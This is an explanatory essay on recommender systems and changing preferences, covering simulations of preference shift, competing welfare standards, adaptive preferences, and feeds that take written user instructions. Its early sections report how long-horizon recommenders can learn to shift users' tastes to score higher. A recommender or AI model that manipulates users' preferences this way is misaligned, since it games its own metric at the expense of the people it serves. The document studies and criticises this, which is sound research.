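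These figures come from recommenders trained and evaluated with full knowledge of the simulated users. When the researchers used the learned model for training instead, the penalised long-horizon recommender still scored much higher, 15.52 to 3.36. The learned model was less reliable for detecting shifts in preferences. It estimated that the unpenalised long-horizon recommender in the table would score 2.05 by natural preferences, when the true score was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, but a company relying on it would have greatly underestimated the shift.

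### Which results depend on the assumed users

Where users' preferences end up depends entirely on the simulation's assumptions. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentives. If $\beta$ had been the same all around the circle, the recommender would have had no such incentive to move users' preferences toward 270 degrees. The simulation also assumes that recommendations affect preferences, since otherwise no recommender could shift them.

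The estimation method's success depends less on how the simulated users drift, because the model had to learn that from data. The model was given the correct rule for how users choose, though it coped with a moderately wrong one. The data also made natural shifts easier to predict, because in half of the simulated histories the recommender offered the same even mixture as the random recommender 80 per cent of the time. A commercial platform's records probably contain far less random content. With real users, the company could check only the predicted choices, and different preferences can lead to the same choices.

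The incentive to change what users want also arises outside particular simulations. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a version of it for users whose preferences can switch from one set to another but not back. If average satisfaction after the switch can be higher than any policy could achieve without it, a system that maximises satisfaction over a long enough horizon will cause the switch. The proof doesn't show whether real feeds can change people that much.

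### Initial, current, final or counterfactual preferences

If preferences change, a welfare target has to specify which ones count. The table applies four standards to the two-period example. The counterfactual standard uses the preferences the user would have had without the recommender, and its figures assume that B's value would still have risen to 0.5 by the second period.

| Preferences used | A twice | B twice |
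|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Current at each showing | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Final | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Counterfactual | 1.2 | 0.9 |

A system scored by users' current preferences, meaning those they hold when they see each item, can score higher by changing the users. These preferences still seem the natural choice, because the person watching is the one who has the experience. In an example from the 2024 paper, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, converting Bob is the best policy by the preferences he holds at each step.

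Judging by final preferences has the advantage of hindsight, since people often understand their lives better afterwards. But this standard gives no weight to what Bob wanted before his conversion, so it favors converting him even if he sees only one item. Similarly, a single showing of B would be worth 0.9 by final preferences.

A system judged by users' initial preferences gains nothing by changing the standard it has to meet, but this approach can lock people in. A platform that went by what someone wanted at sixteen would still be serving a teenager's tastes twenty years later. Using initial preferences also does not remove every reason to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his initial preferences should push him into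 poetry and keep him there.

The counterfactual standard allows for ordinary change, but it doesn't count any improvement that people would not have made by themselves. A service that helped someone understand opera would get no credit for their new enjoyment of it. The standard also depends on what "without the recommender" means. Carroll and colleagues used a random feed in their simulation, but someone without TikTok's recommender would probably be on another app or watching television.

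The 2024 paper compares eight standards and finds that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious standard allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the user could come to have. Suppose that under inaction the user sees A once and B once, which is worth 1.0 by the initial preferences in the example and 1.5 by the later ones. The standard then rules out both showing B twice, which is worth only 0.8 by the initial preferences, and showing A twice, which is worth only 1.2 by the later ones.

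Shortening the horizon doesn't solve the problem either. A system that optimizes only for the next click will recommend clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

### Acquired tastes and meta-preferences

The example doesn't specify what A and B are. If A is pop and B is jazz, a user who comes to love jazz may be grateful, but if B is a stream of people gambling, the influence is close to harm even though the numbers are the same. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case, noting that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with identical mathematics.

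Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that users' own views of a change in their preferences should determine whether it is acceptable. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so as not to miss out on dishes that contain them. A recommender that changed his taste in this way would benefit him, but it would be penalised under a rule against every departure from the preferences a random feed would produce. They also argue that it would be bad for a recommender to keep people stuck with tastes they want to lose.

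They suggest that a platform could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a person's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. It could also tell users what it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them say whether they really have that taste. How the change happens also matters, since someone might want to get into jazz by hearing more of it but object if the app hid everything else.

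Meta-preferences would distinguish the jazz case from the gambling case, but they can change too. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a recommender could change a user's meta-preferences, then change the user's preferences with their apparent approval. They cite work suggesting that meta-preferences are more stable, but say that nobody knows how easily a recommender could change them. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a mild wish to enjoy opera would hardly justify a month of opera recommendations for someone who strongly prefers other music.

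Meta-preferences are also stated preferences, so they have the same weaknesses as answers about what people would "ideally" read. To ask for consent, a platform must also first predict how a video will change someone, and even the simulation's learned model predicted this only roughly. Consent is most convincing when the person wanted the change beforehand and is still glad of it afterwards, but Bob would only be glad of it afterwards.

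### Evidence from real users

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders cause undesirable preference shifts in practice. The evidence is still thin, partly because what people watch may change either because their tastes have changed or because the recommender has learned more about the tastes they already had.

The campaign of celebrity bedtime reminders described earlier shows how hard it is to tell a change in users' tastes from better matching. Use between 1 and 5 a.m. was still 3.6 per cent higher eight weeks later, and a log of viewing time would look much the same if the campaign had given people a new taste for late-night videos. But *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports that the platform boosted the reminders only until a user had received one, and that over the next eight weeks users' feeds contained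 relatively more games and anime and less about books and cars. One short clip of a celebrity saying goodnight is unlikely to have made people like games, so better matching is the more plausible explanation.

Experiments on political attitudes have mostly found little short-term change. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had nearly 9,000 people choose from manipulated recommendations on a copy of YouTube. More partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect across four experiments. Andrew Guess, one of the researchers, said they can rule out modest short-term effects on opinion (Princeton SPIA). They can't rule out effects of long exposure or effects on small groups of vulnerable users.

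In a seven-week field experiment on X in 2023, switching users from a chronological feed to the ranked one shifted some of their political opinions in a conservative direction, but the reverse switch had no comparable effect. This asymmetry suggests that some effects of a ranked feed persist after users leave it, although neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with.

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) compared bots that copied real users' viewing with bots that followed the recommendations by a fixed rule. Following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing on average, especially for bots with heavily partisan histories. When bots switched to moderate videos, the sidebar stopped reflecting their earlier partisan viewing within about 30 videos. These results are evidence against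 the idea that YouTube's recommender pushes everyone towards extremes, but they aren't direct evidence about preference shifts, because bots have no preferences.

Simulated people are not a substitute for real ones either. *SimUSER* (2025) used a language model to simulate 50 users and showed them only action and horror films. The simulated users tended to rate those genres higher after scrolling through more than 20 pages, but the model may have learned from its training text that people come to like what they see often.

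Opinions about politics are also different from tastes in content. A person can watch a hundred partisan videos and come to want more of them without changing their mind on the issue. To detect such a change in taste, researchers would need to randomly assign users different feeds for months, then offer everyone the same choices and ask the same questions.

### Tastes that wear out

In the simulation, users' preferences drift towards what they see. Repeated exposure can also make people like something less, such as a favourite song they have heard too often. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* summarises a mathematical model, published in 2026, in which enjoyment of a style first rises with familiarity and then falls.

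A platform can go wrong in this model by ending its tests too early. Suppose a familiar style is worth 0.5 to a listener at each hearing, while an unfamiliar one is worth 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.6, and 0.8 from the fourth hearing on, until it too goes stale. After three hearings, the familiar style leads by 1.5 to 1.2, so a platform that stops there will drop the new one. After ten, the new style would have led by 6.8 to 5.0. Knight's example is hip-hop, which many listeners disliked at first. It might never have spread if an algorithm had tested it on disco fans for a few weeks.

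A platform can also go wrong by treating engagement as a measure of fixed quality. It plays a good song until the listener tires of it, records the falling engagement and never learns that a rest would restore the pleasure. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, describes how such a system can end up alternating between an overplayed good item and a mediocre one. The system's predictions can be very accurate as long as it keeps recommending items in the same way.

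In Knight's model, moderately inaccurate predictions can make listeners better off in the long run, because mistakes introduce them to new styles and give them a break from old favourites. Too much inaccuracy makes them worse off again. The model uses no data from human participants, and a direct test would take years. Dolan suggests comparing streaming records from before and after precise recommendation arrived to see whether people now tire of styles faster.

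Knight's conclusions also depend on how the model measures welfare. It uses enjoyment at the time, and therefore current preferences. A disco fan who comes to love hip-hop counts as better off, even though the platform should have dropped hip-hop according to the fan's initial preferences. Knight recommends that platforms judge recommendations over longer periods, but in Carroll and colleagues' simulation the long horizon drove users to 270 degrees. They disagree less about how recommenders work than about whether the new taste is an improvement, and a rise in reported satisfaction can't show whether it is. A platform could learn more by asking people which tastes they would like to acquire before it starts to change their preferences.

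## Adaptive preferences: coming to want what is available

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox who can't reach some ripe grapes declares them too green to eat. Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), used the fox to question whether satisfying people's wants is a good test of a just society. For a utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he expects to go without them, so his opinion can hardly justify making him go without. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. In the extreme case, where people always come to want exactly what they have, a measure of satisfied wants couldn't help anyone choose between policies, because it would rate them all equally.

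A recommender can influence tastes by what it leaves out as well as by what it shows. Suppose Ruth's music service has offered her almost nothing but country music for eight years. In its monthly satisfaction survey, she always honestly answers 5 out of 5.

### Sour grapes and other changes of taste

On Elster's account, an adaptive preference comes from a causal process that the person neither controls nor notices. Wanting something out of reach is uncomfortable, and the discomfort goes away if the thing comes to seem less desirable. Ruth would fit this account only if she had wanted jazz, found that the service had none, and then come to think of jazz as pretentious.

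People can also lower their desires on purpose, as Stoics and Buddhists advise. Luc Bovens, in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), argues that this "character planning" leaves a person's preferences coherent, while sour grapes does not. Ruth's tastes would be incoherent, for instance, if she scorned jazz for its improvisation but loved improvisation by country guitarists.

Nussbaum explains in *Women and Human Development* that Elster also distinguishes adaptation from learning. He expects preference changes based on experience to last, while adaptive preferences reverse when the options change. Someone who prefers the city when living in the city and the country when living in the country has probably adapted.

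Adaptation also differs from a preference shift caused by exposure. Suppose Ruth once valued country and jazz equally, at 0.6. If eight years of listening have raised country to 0.8, exposure has changed her taste. If country is still at 0.6 but jazz has fallen to 0.4 because she can't have it, the cause is sour grapes. She picks country by the same margin in both cases. One way to tell them apart would be to announce that jazz is coming next month. If its absence had lowered her opinion of jazz, that opinion should begin to recover at the news. A liking for country that came from listening should not change until she hears something else.

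Elster also proposed a check that an outsider can apply. If a person wants something and is free either to have it or not to have it, necessity can't have produced the want. Ruth is not free to play anything else on her service, so her preference fails the check. That shows only that she could have adapted. To learn whether she did, an outsider would need to know what she liked eight years ago and why she stopped liking it. Because adaptation is unconscious, Ruth might not be able to say.

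Sour grapes, where people stop wanting something because they can't have it, may be fairly rare among users of recommender systems. It requires knowing about the unavailable option, and a feed doesn't show what it has left out. Users who have never noticed that anything is missing have no frustrated wish to get rid of, but they may still be content with very little.

### Contentment among deprived people

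The economist Amartya Sen worries about people who have been without something for so long that they don't think to want it. His best-known example, as Nussbaum reports it, is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 45.6 per cent of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows in India tended to be especially badly off in health and nutrition. Sen concluded that people who quietly accept deprivation express less dissatisfaction with it, and that utilitarians then treat this distorted result as authoritative in their calculations.

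Nussbaum adds cases from her own visits to India. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln where women were paid less than men for heavier work, and she didn't complain because she thought that was how things were. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, severely malnourished women with no reliable clean water did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. After a government awareness programme, they protested to the local authorities and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

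The women became more discontented while their lives improved, so a monthly satisfaction survey might well have made the programme look like a failure. But Nussbaum says the women were happy with the changes and wouldn't have chosen to go back, so asking them to compare the two ways of life would have made it look like a success.

Nussbaum thinks Elster's account rules out too many preferences. She once wanted to be the best opera singer in the world and gave that up, as most people give up wanting to fly or to play professional basketball. These changes have the structure of sour grapes, but they are often good for people. She argues that the Indian cases are different because the women had stopped wanting, or had never learned to want, things that every human being has a right to. Her test therefore requires a theory of which goods are central to a human life. With such a theory, an outsider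 can apply the test by looking at someone's circumstances, without knowing how that person's preferences developed.

The test gives little reason to doubt Ruth. Nussbaum is writing about how to choose basic political principles, and she allows that preferences may be a valuable guide elsewhere. Lacking jazz is also much less serious than lacking clean water. Nussbaum's argument would be stronger if Ruth's service were a job site that had shown her only low-paid cleaning work for eight years. Then Ruth's five out of five would be a poor reason to leave the site as it is.

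### Khader's definition and its risks

The philosopher Serene Khader defines adaptive preferences by both their history and their effect on the person's life. As Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Khader considers a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that do not support basic flourishing, and we don't think the person would have formed it in better conditions.

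Liking country music is consistent with flourishing, so Ruth's preference doesn't meet the first part of Khader's definition, however it formed. If she stopped liking jazz because she couldn't get it, her preference is adaptive on Elster's account but not on Khader's. The accounts conflict because Elster asks how a preference arose, while Khader mainly asks whether someone should intervene.

An outsider can investigate the first two parts of Khader's definition, but the third requires a guess about what the person would have wanted in a different life. Khader also warns of three mistakes that outsiders make, and a streaming company could make all of them with Ruth:

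- It could mistake an external constraint for a state of mind. Ruth may listen to country because she can't afford the subscription that includes everything else, while still wanting the rest.
- It could overlook a trade-off. She may know that other services have more music and prefer this one because it is simple to use while driving.
- It could fail to recognise a good life that is unlike its own employees' lives. Someone who has played the same forty songs at family parties for years may be getting more from music than a person who hears forty new ones a week.

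### In defence of adjusting to what is possible

Some philosophers go further than Nussbaum and hold that adaptive preferences are rational unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. What was available has partly shaped nearly everyone's tastes. A child who grows up with her grandmother's cooking will probably prefer it for life, and few people would call this a distortion. Wanting what one can get is also practical, since people can make progress on goals within their reach.

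On this view, a preference is suspect if the person would reject it on reflection, and sound if she would endorse it. An outsider can't apply this test without asking her. The service could tell Ruth that it has offered her only country music because of the licences it bought, and ask whether she minds. If she says that her parents played these songs and she wants nothing else, she has endorsed her taste knowing one of its causes.

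It is hard to decide how much reflection to require. People can endorse almost anything if they think about it briefly enough. Ruth, for example, can sincerely endorse her love of country music with no idea what she would be turning down. But nobody could pass a test that required full knowledge of every alternative.

### How common is adaptation?

The evidence is mixed, even in the field where the idea has had the most influence. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* reports that in Indian surveys, richer people reported more illness than poorer people, although they had higher life expectancy and lower mortality, as Sen's argument would predict. But Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, found that Indians with no education reported more sickness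 and poorer health than those with the most education. They call for a "less dismissive and pessimistic view" of what people say about their own health.

Comparing people's reports with their own medical tests is more informative than comparing groups. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, did this for hypertension and lung disease and found that self-reports substantially understated both. They also note that people's ratings of their overall health predict mortality well, so the errors don't show that people had adapted. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, and someone who has never seen a doctor may not know they have it. Sen's comparison of widows and widowers has other possible explanations too. The widows may have been reluctant to complain to an official, and the widowers may have complained more than usual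 because they had lost the person who looked after them.

Robeyns also describes a British study of choices rather than health, in which Tania Burchardt used data on people born in 1970 and found that their aspirations depended on their social and economic background. Among 16-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to stay. This fits the idea that people adapt to what they have known, though some of these teenagers may have judged correctly that they would get less out of staying on. David Clark, reviewing research on developing countries in the same year, found only limited support for the adaptation argument. Robeyns concludes that adaptation is real, but that it is easy to think you see it where it doesn't exist.

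None of these studies concerns music or media, where the options matter less and are much easier to change. Researchers could therefore experiment with those options in ways they could not with access to clean water.

### Separating adaptation from settled taste

Ruth's score of 5 has at least three possible explanations. She may have a settled taste for country, she may have gone off jazz because it was out of reach, or she may never have heard enough of anything else to miss it. The service could test these explanations by adding jazz, soul and folk for several months and then removing them. If Elster is right about which preference changes reverse, the results should differ depending on which explanation is true.

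| Why Ruth is content | Rating today | With other music available | After the other music is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled taste | 5 | Tries it and mostly returns to country | Hardly notices |
| Sour grapes | 5 | Comes to value it again | Loses interest in it again |
| Never knew the alternatives | 5 | Comes to like some of it | Misses it |

The ratings are identical at the start, so the service couldn't work out which explanation is right by analyzing them. Later ratings may also be misleading. If Ruth has used 5 to mean "as good as music services get", she may give the old catalogue a 3 once she has tried a bigger one. That wouldn't mean she had enjoyed the old songs any less at the time.

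She has to hear the other music, not just have it available in the catalogue. She will learn nothing from a million new songs if the recommender has learned from eight years of data to play her country music. Even adding a control for variety may not help. Stray and colleagues cite research in which controls that did nothing could make users more satisfied, and other research in which users didn't notice the large effects of controls that worked.

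Real exposure is an old test of preferences. Nussbaum notes that John Stuart Mill defended liberty partly by arguing that people who have lived both with and without it prefer to have it. But exposure can create a preference as well as reveal one, as in the simulations of changing tastes. If Ruth loves soul after six months, she may have discovered a taste she already had or acquired a new one. Her first reactions would help a little in telling which, since a liking that appears on the first evening is less likely to come from repetition.

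A further complication is that people tend to value whatever they already have. Let $d$ be the monthly value to Ruth of having the wide catalogue instead of the narrow one, leaving familiarity aside, and let $a$ be the extra value she gives to whichever catalogue she is used to. The least she would accept to switch for a month is then

$$\text{narrow to wide: } a - d \qquad\qquad \text{wide to narrow: } a + d$$

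The service could randomly give some of its country listeners the wide catalogue, wait until they are used to it, and then offer both groups money to switch. Half the difference between the amounts the two groups ask for is $d$. If people on the narrow catalogue ask for \$2 on average and people on the wide one ask for \$6, then $d$ is \$2 and $a$ is \$4. The wide catalogue suits them better, even though neither group would switch without payment and both might report full satisfaction. This calculation assumes that people get equally attached to either catalogue, which may be wrong if a narrow one is easier to get to know.

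Welfare economics is still possible when preferences adapt in this way. In *Can We Maintain Normative Individualism when Allowing for Preferences to Be Adaptive?*, the economist von Weizsäcker shows that if people value the status quo more highly because of what they have consumed before, a series of changes that they welcome one by one never leads back to where they started. Their choices therefore still give a consistent ordering of improvements, but they can get stuck with what they have. In the example, the average listener on the narrow catalogue turns down a free move to one that is worth \$2 a month more to them, and if they already had the other catalogue, they would turn down a free move back.

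### Finding out what one wants

Étienne Brown's *Recommended Selves* does not discuss adaptive preferences, but its account of authenticity offers a reason to widen Ruth's catalogue without calling her taste defective. Brown holds that people are authentic to the extent that they act on desires they reflectively endorse and understand what those desires are. Ruth does well at acting on desires she endorses, because she plays what she wants and has no wish to want anything else. She may understand her desires less well, since she has had few occasions to find out what else she might like.

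One of Brown's examples is Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. The recommendations raised a question for her to think about but didn't settle it. A service that showed her only what she already asked for might never have raised that question. Brown therefore sees a tension between giving users more control and helping them discover things. Ruth would have the same problem with a search box, because she can't search for music she has never heard of.

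Recommendations can also mislead people about themselves. In an invented case, Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim, sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women and concludes that she must behave like one. She sees them because she lives in a part of London where many Muslims live. Ruth could similarly mistake herself for a country person, when the service has played her country music for eight years because it had licences for little else. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their choices. An explanation would help Ruth judge her own taste, and it would cost the service less than a new catalogue.

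Ruth's reflective endorsement is still weaker evidence than it would be if she had heard other music. A person can wholeheartedly want the only thing available to her, so we would miss the problem that worries Sen if we judged authenticity only by whether her desires agree with one another.

### Who may discount a person's satisfaction?

If designers can dismiss satisfaction as adaptation, they seem free to overrule anyone. Nussbaum reports that critics ask feminists who challenge women's acceptance of bad treatment what right they have to tell real women what is good for them. The philosopher Jessica Begon describes a related worry that discounting people's firmly held preferences casts doubt on their rationality and further excludes groups who are already marginalised. Disability is a hard case. Many disabled people deny that their disability is a disadvantage, and *Disability, rationality,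 and justice* argues that routinely mistrusting them is an injustice, but that accepting every report of satisfaction would leave some mistreatment unnoticed.

Begon replies that the objection confuses two uses of the term "adaptive preference". We can doubt what a report shows without doubting the person's ability to reason. Jayamma may have been sensible not to waste energy on a wage she couldn't change, but her silence was no evidence that the wage was fair.

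Nussbaum replies that governments should aim to give people capabilities, meaning real opportunities, and leave them free not to use those opportunities. A woman with access to good food may still choose to fast. For Ruth, this would mean offering her jazz and letting her skip it. But offering is harder to distinguish from imposing in a feed than in a village. If the service plays Ruth thirty songs a day and makes three of them unfamiliar, she loses three songs she would have enjoyed. That may be justified for a few weeks, especially if the service tells her what it is doing and lets her turn it off. It would be harder to justify after a year in which she had skipped every unfamiliar song.

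Companies can also interpret their customers' satisfaction or dissatisfaction in whichever way suits their own interests. A music service can restrict its catalogue to save money and then cite its customers' satisfaction as proof that nobody wants more. The same service could promote music on which it pays lower royalties and dismiss complaints by saying that people haven't got used to it yet.

Khader's approach would put some limits on both. She proposes that a practitioner who suspects adaptation should first talk with the people concerned about how the preference affects their lives, then look for a strategy with them. A platform can't talk at length with every listener, but it could do so with a few hundred and let them help decide what a fair trial of other music would be. Under this approach, a platform that suspected adaptation would have a reason to ask Ruth more questions and offer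 her more music, but not to replace her answers with its own.

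## Feeds that take instructions in users' own words

Several large platforms now let users write to the recommender at any time, without waiting for a survey. On 13 October 2026, Meta announced that Facebook users could describe in ordinary language what they want to see more or less of. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that recommendations respond immediately, and that Facebook will ask follow-up questions when someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested". Sunil (2026) reports in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* that Instagram got a version for Reels in December 2025 and for its Feed and Explore pages in June 2026.

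Threads, Meta's text-based social network, has a more public control. A user writes a post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more about podcasts, for example, and the feed changes for three days. Other people can repost a request to apply it to their own feeds, according to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026). But someone who wants fewer posts about gambling or miscarriage may not want to say so publicly. TikTok instead has sliders for broad topics, which Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* describes.

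### How a language model turns a request into a ranking

A recommender scores one item at a time, whereas a request for posts that are funny but not mean could apply to millions of them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, bridge this gap by having a language model judge how well an item fits the request. The judgement then becomes one more term in the usual weighted sum:

$$\text{score}(u,i,r) = \sum_k w_k f_k(u,i) + w_{\text{control}}\, v(u,i,r)$$

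Each $f_k(u,i)$ is a prediction about user $u$ and item $i$, such as the chance of a like. The new term, $v(u,i,r)$, estimates how satisfied the user would be with the item given the request $r$, and $w_{\text{control}}$ sets how much the request counts.

Running a language model on every item for every request would be too slow for a platform with billions of posts, so Carroll and colleagues collect a sample of its judgements in advance and train two smaller models to predict them. One turns the user's request into a list of numbers, and the other turns each item into a list of the same length. Multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results gives an estimate of $v$.

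Suppose the request becomes (0.8, −0.6), where the first number stands for humour and the second for meanness. A gentle sketch with the numbers (0.9, 0.1) scores $0.8 \times 0.9 - 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.66$. A cruel prank with (0.8, 0.9) scores 0.10. Real lists of numbers are much longer, and their entries rarely have such clear meanings. The platform can compute each item's list in advance, so a new request requires only one new list.

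The training data consisted of 220,000 simulated preferences. One language model generated requests on behalf of MovieLens users, including aspirational requests for personal growth, and another scored how well films matched them. The users never judged the matches themselves. The formula's "stated preference" term is therefore a language model's interpretation of a statement. If someone asks for films that will make them a better listener, the ranking depends on the model's estimate of which films would do that.

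Carroll and colleagues tested the method on 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each user spent eight minutes looking for recommendations using only genre and decade filters, and eight minutes using the filters plus written requests. The first four rows give average answers on a 7-point scale.

| | Filters only | Filters and written requests |
|---|---|---|
| Could easily express preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 |
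| Felt in control | 4.4 | 5.4 |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Effort required | 3.4 | 3.6 |
| Recommended films already watched | 15% | 5% |
| Recommended films marked "Interested" | 14% | 16% |

The differences in effort and in "Interested" taps were not statistically significant, though with 19 people only a large difference would have been. Some participants were the researchers' personal connections, and everyone could see which version had the new feature, so politeness may have raised the ratings. The fall in already watched films is harder to explain that way. Nobody watched any of the recommended films as part of the study, so it measured satisfaction with the list of recommendations, not with watching the films.

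The study also gave requests a very large weight, 0.995, and combined films' positions in the request and engagement rankings instead of their raw scores. If the two weights add up to one, moving up one place in the request ranking counted as much as moving up 199 places in the engagement ranking. The results may not carry over to a platform that gives requests a small weight.

In a separate simulation, a language model wrote requests intended to make one MovieLens user's recommendations resemble another's. The requests removed roughly 30 to 45 per cent of the difference that remained after the best combination of filters. This shows that written requests can steer a recommender precisely. But the model could see the target list while writing, whereas a real user has to work out what they want and how to describe it.

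People's descriptions of their tastes contain a lot of information. *Text as the Richest Preference Signal* compares predictions from free-text profiles with those from collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's tastes from the histories of people who behaved similarly. Text did much better for users with little history and remained competitive as histories grew. Combining text with behaviour worked best. This is a good reason to use both for prediction, but it does not show which should take priority when a person asks for one thing and clicks on another.

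A system can give users' instructions priority only if it records which of its inputs are instructions. *Textual User Taste* (2026) describes an audio recommender in which a language model writes a profile of each listener from a summary of their behaviour. Listeners can add a note, such as "more jazz". The system keeps these notes apart from the behavioural data so that the model can distinguish stated preferences from inferred ones.

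### When an instruction and later behaviour disagree

Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, imagines someone who spends two weeks reading everything about a serious illness while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring and both of them move on, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness. Suppose the person now writes "less about this illness, more local news", but watches some videos about the illness a few days later.

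One approach is to weigh the instruction against other signals. According to Trattner, Meta says that Facebook combines written instructions with its existing signals. Meta's *User Control* similarly describes a "Not interested" tap as feedback that its recommendation systems take into account. The table uses invented numbers to show what can happen when a request has a weight of 0.4.

| | Score from behaviour | Fit with the request | Total score |
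|---|---|---|---|
| Local news video | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| Illness video, when the person writes the request | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| Illness video, after the person watches a few more | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.84 |

The request works at first, but after a few more views the illness videos return to the top. The person has not withdrawn the request and would have no way of knowing that it had stopped working. If behavioural scores can't exceed 1, any weight above 0.75 would keep the local news video ahead in this example. A weight that high would also let the request dominate the ranking of everything else it applies to.

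Trattner proposes instead that some instructions should be binding within a stated scope and for a stated time. Reducing a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests, and users should be able to tell which one they are making. A month's pause should last a month even if the person reads a related article in the second week. The pause should not remove accounts they follow or stop them from searching for the topic. Trattner would still let platforms adjust a softer "show less" request based on later behaviour, provided they make this clear.

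The case for binding instructions rests on the user's authority over their own feed. If someone cancels their newspaper for August, the newsagent should stop delivering it, even if the customer would have enjoyed August more with a paper. The newsagent doesn't need a theory of the customer's welfare, and shouldn't resume deliveries because the customer glanced at a headline in the shop. Likewise, a platform asked to pause a topic only has to know what the user asked for. It can honour the request without assuming that the request is stable, that another wording would have produced the same answer, or that the user is better off without the topic.

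For the same reason, a company can't cite the number of requests it has honoured as evidence that its users are better off. Trattner similarly argues that testing whether controls work as promised would not show that resetting a feed improves anyone's mental health.

Users seem to have more authority over what a feed leaves out than over what it adds. Honouring a request to see less of something has little effect on other people, whereas to honour a request for more, the platform has to find and promote it. According to Connor Hayes, the head of Threads, Dear Algo rejects requests for content that the app doesn't allow or recommend, or has too little of (Technology Magazine, *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'*). So a platform could reasonably decline to promote dieting videos to someone with an eating disorder who asked for them, but it would be much harder to justify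 ignoring that person's request to see fewer.

Later behaviour is often what an instruction was meant to overrule. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of overuse, a user's reflective self might write "no more poker videos" and the impulsive self might then watch one. If watching it weakens the instruction, the impulsive self can cancel the instruction without the reflective self's agreement. There is still a reasonable case for letting behaviour modify instructions, because people forget what they wrote, and a request from March may no longer suit them in October. But an end date also protects people who change their minds, as does asking after a few months whether they still want the topic excluded.

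A Dear Algo request lasts three days, but its effects can last longer. Hayes says that if users engage with a lot of the content they requested, the main algorithm should learn to keep showing it. Someone who asks for basketball during the playoffs will see a lot of it and probably watch some because it is there. They could then still be getting basketball in the summer.

Even a binding instruction depends on how accurately the system recognises the topic. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate videos are about the illness, and the system detects 90 per cent of them but also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It removes 45 videos correctly and 19 by mistake, and misses 5. A user who sees one of those five may conclude that the platform ignored the request. Trattner therefore wants platforms to show users how they interpreted a request and let them correct it.

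### Do people use the controls, and do they work?

Older controls have a poor record. Carroll and colleagues cite research finding that people rarely use buttons such as "See less often", and work by Mozilla finding that the buttons often don't work. Tech and Social Cohesion describes a case from a 2023 report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. A Facebook user with health anxiety asked for "less of this" over 100 times and still saw distressing medical posts. One case can't show how often this happens. But if pressing a button changes nothing, people will probably stop pressing it, so low use is weak evidence that they are happy with their feeds.

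People may also forget their own instructions once they start scrolling. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts users to reconsider their preferences as they watch. For example, if someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, the extension suggests a preference for avoiding video games. It adds and removes videos to match these preferences. It also simulates viewing behaviour, because YouTube's recommender would otherwise keep learning from what the person watches.

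In a ten-day study with 15 people, some used the full system, which prompted them to refine their preferences, and the others used a version without prompts. People with the full system refined their preferences 11.5 times on average. The others averaged 0.14, which would be a single refinement among seven people. Videos that users wanted to see made up 49.3 per cent of the feeds and 58.7 per cent of watch time with the full system, compared with 20.3 and 21.0 per cent without prompts.

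Watch time changed along with the feed, so a log of the unassisted group's viewing would have misrepresented what they were willing to watch. But the prompts may have created some of the preferences they recorded. A person asked about video games just after disliking a gaming clip may say they want to avoid games altogether, and might have answered differently the next morning. This would be a bigger problem if the answer were used as a welfare target than if it were used as an instruction the person could easily withdraw.

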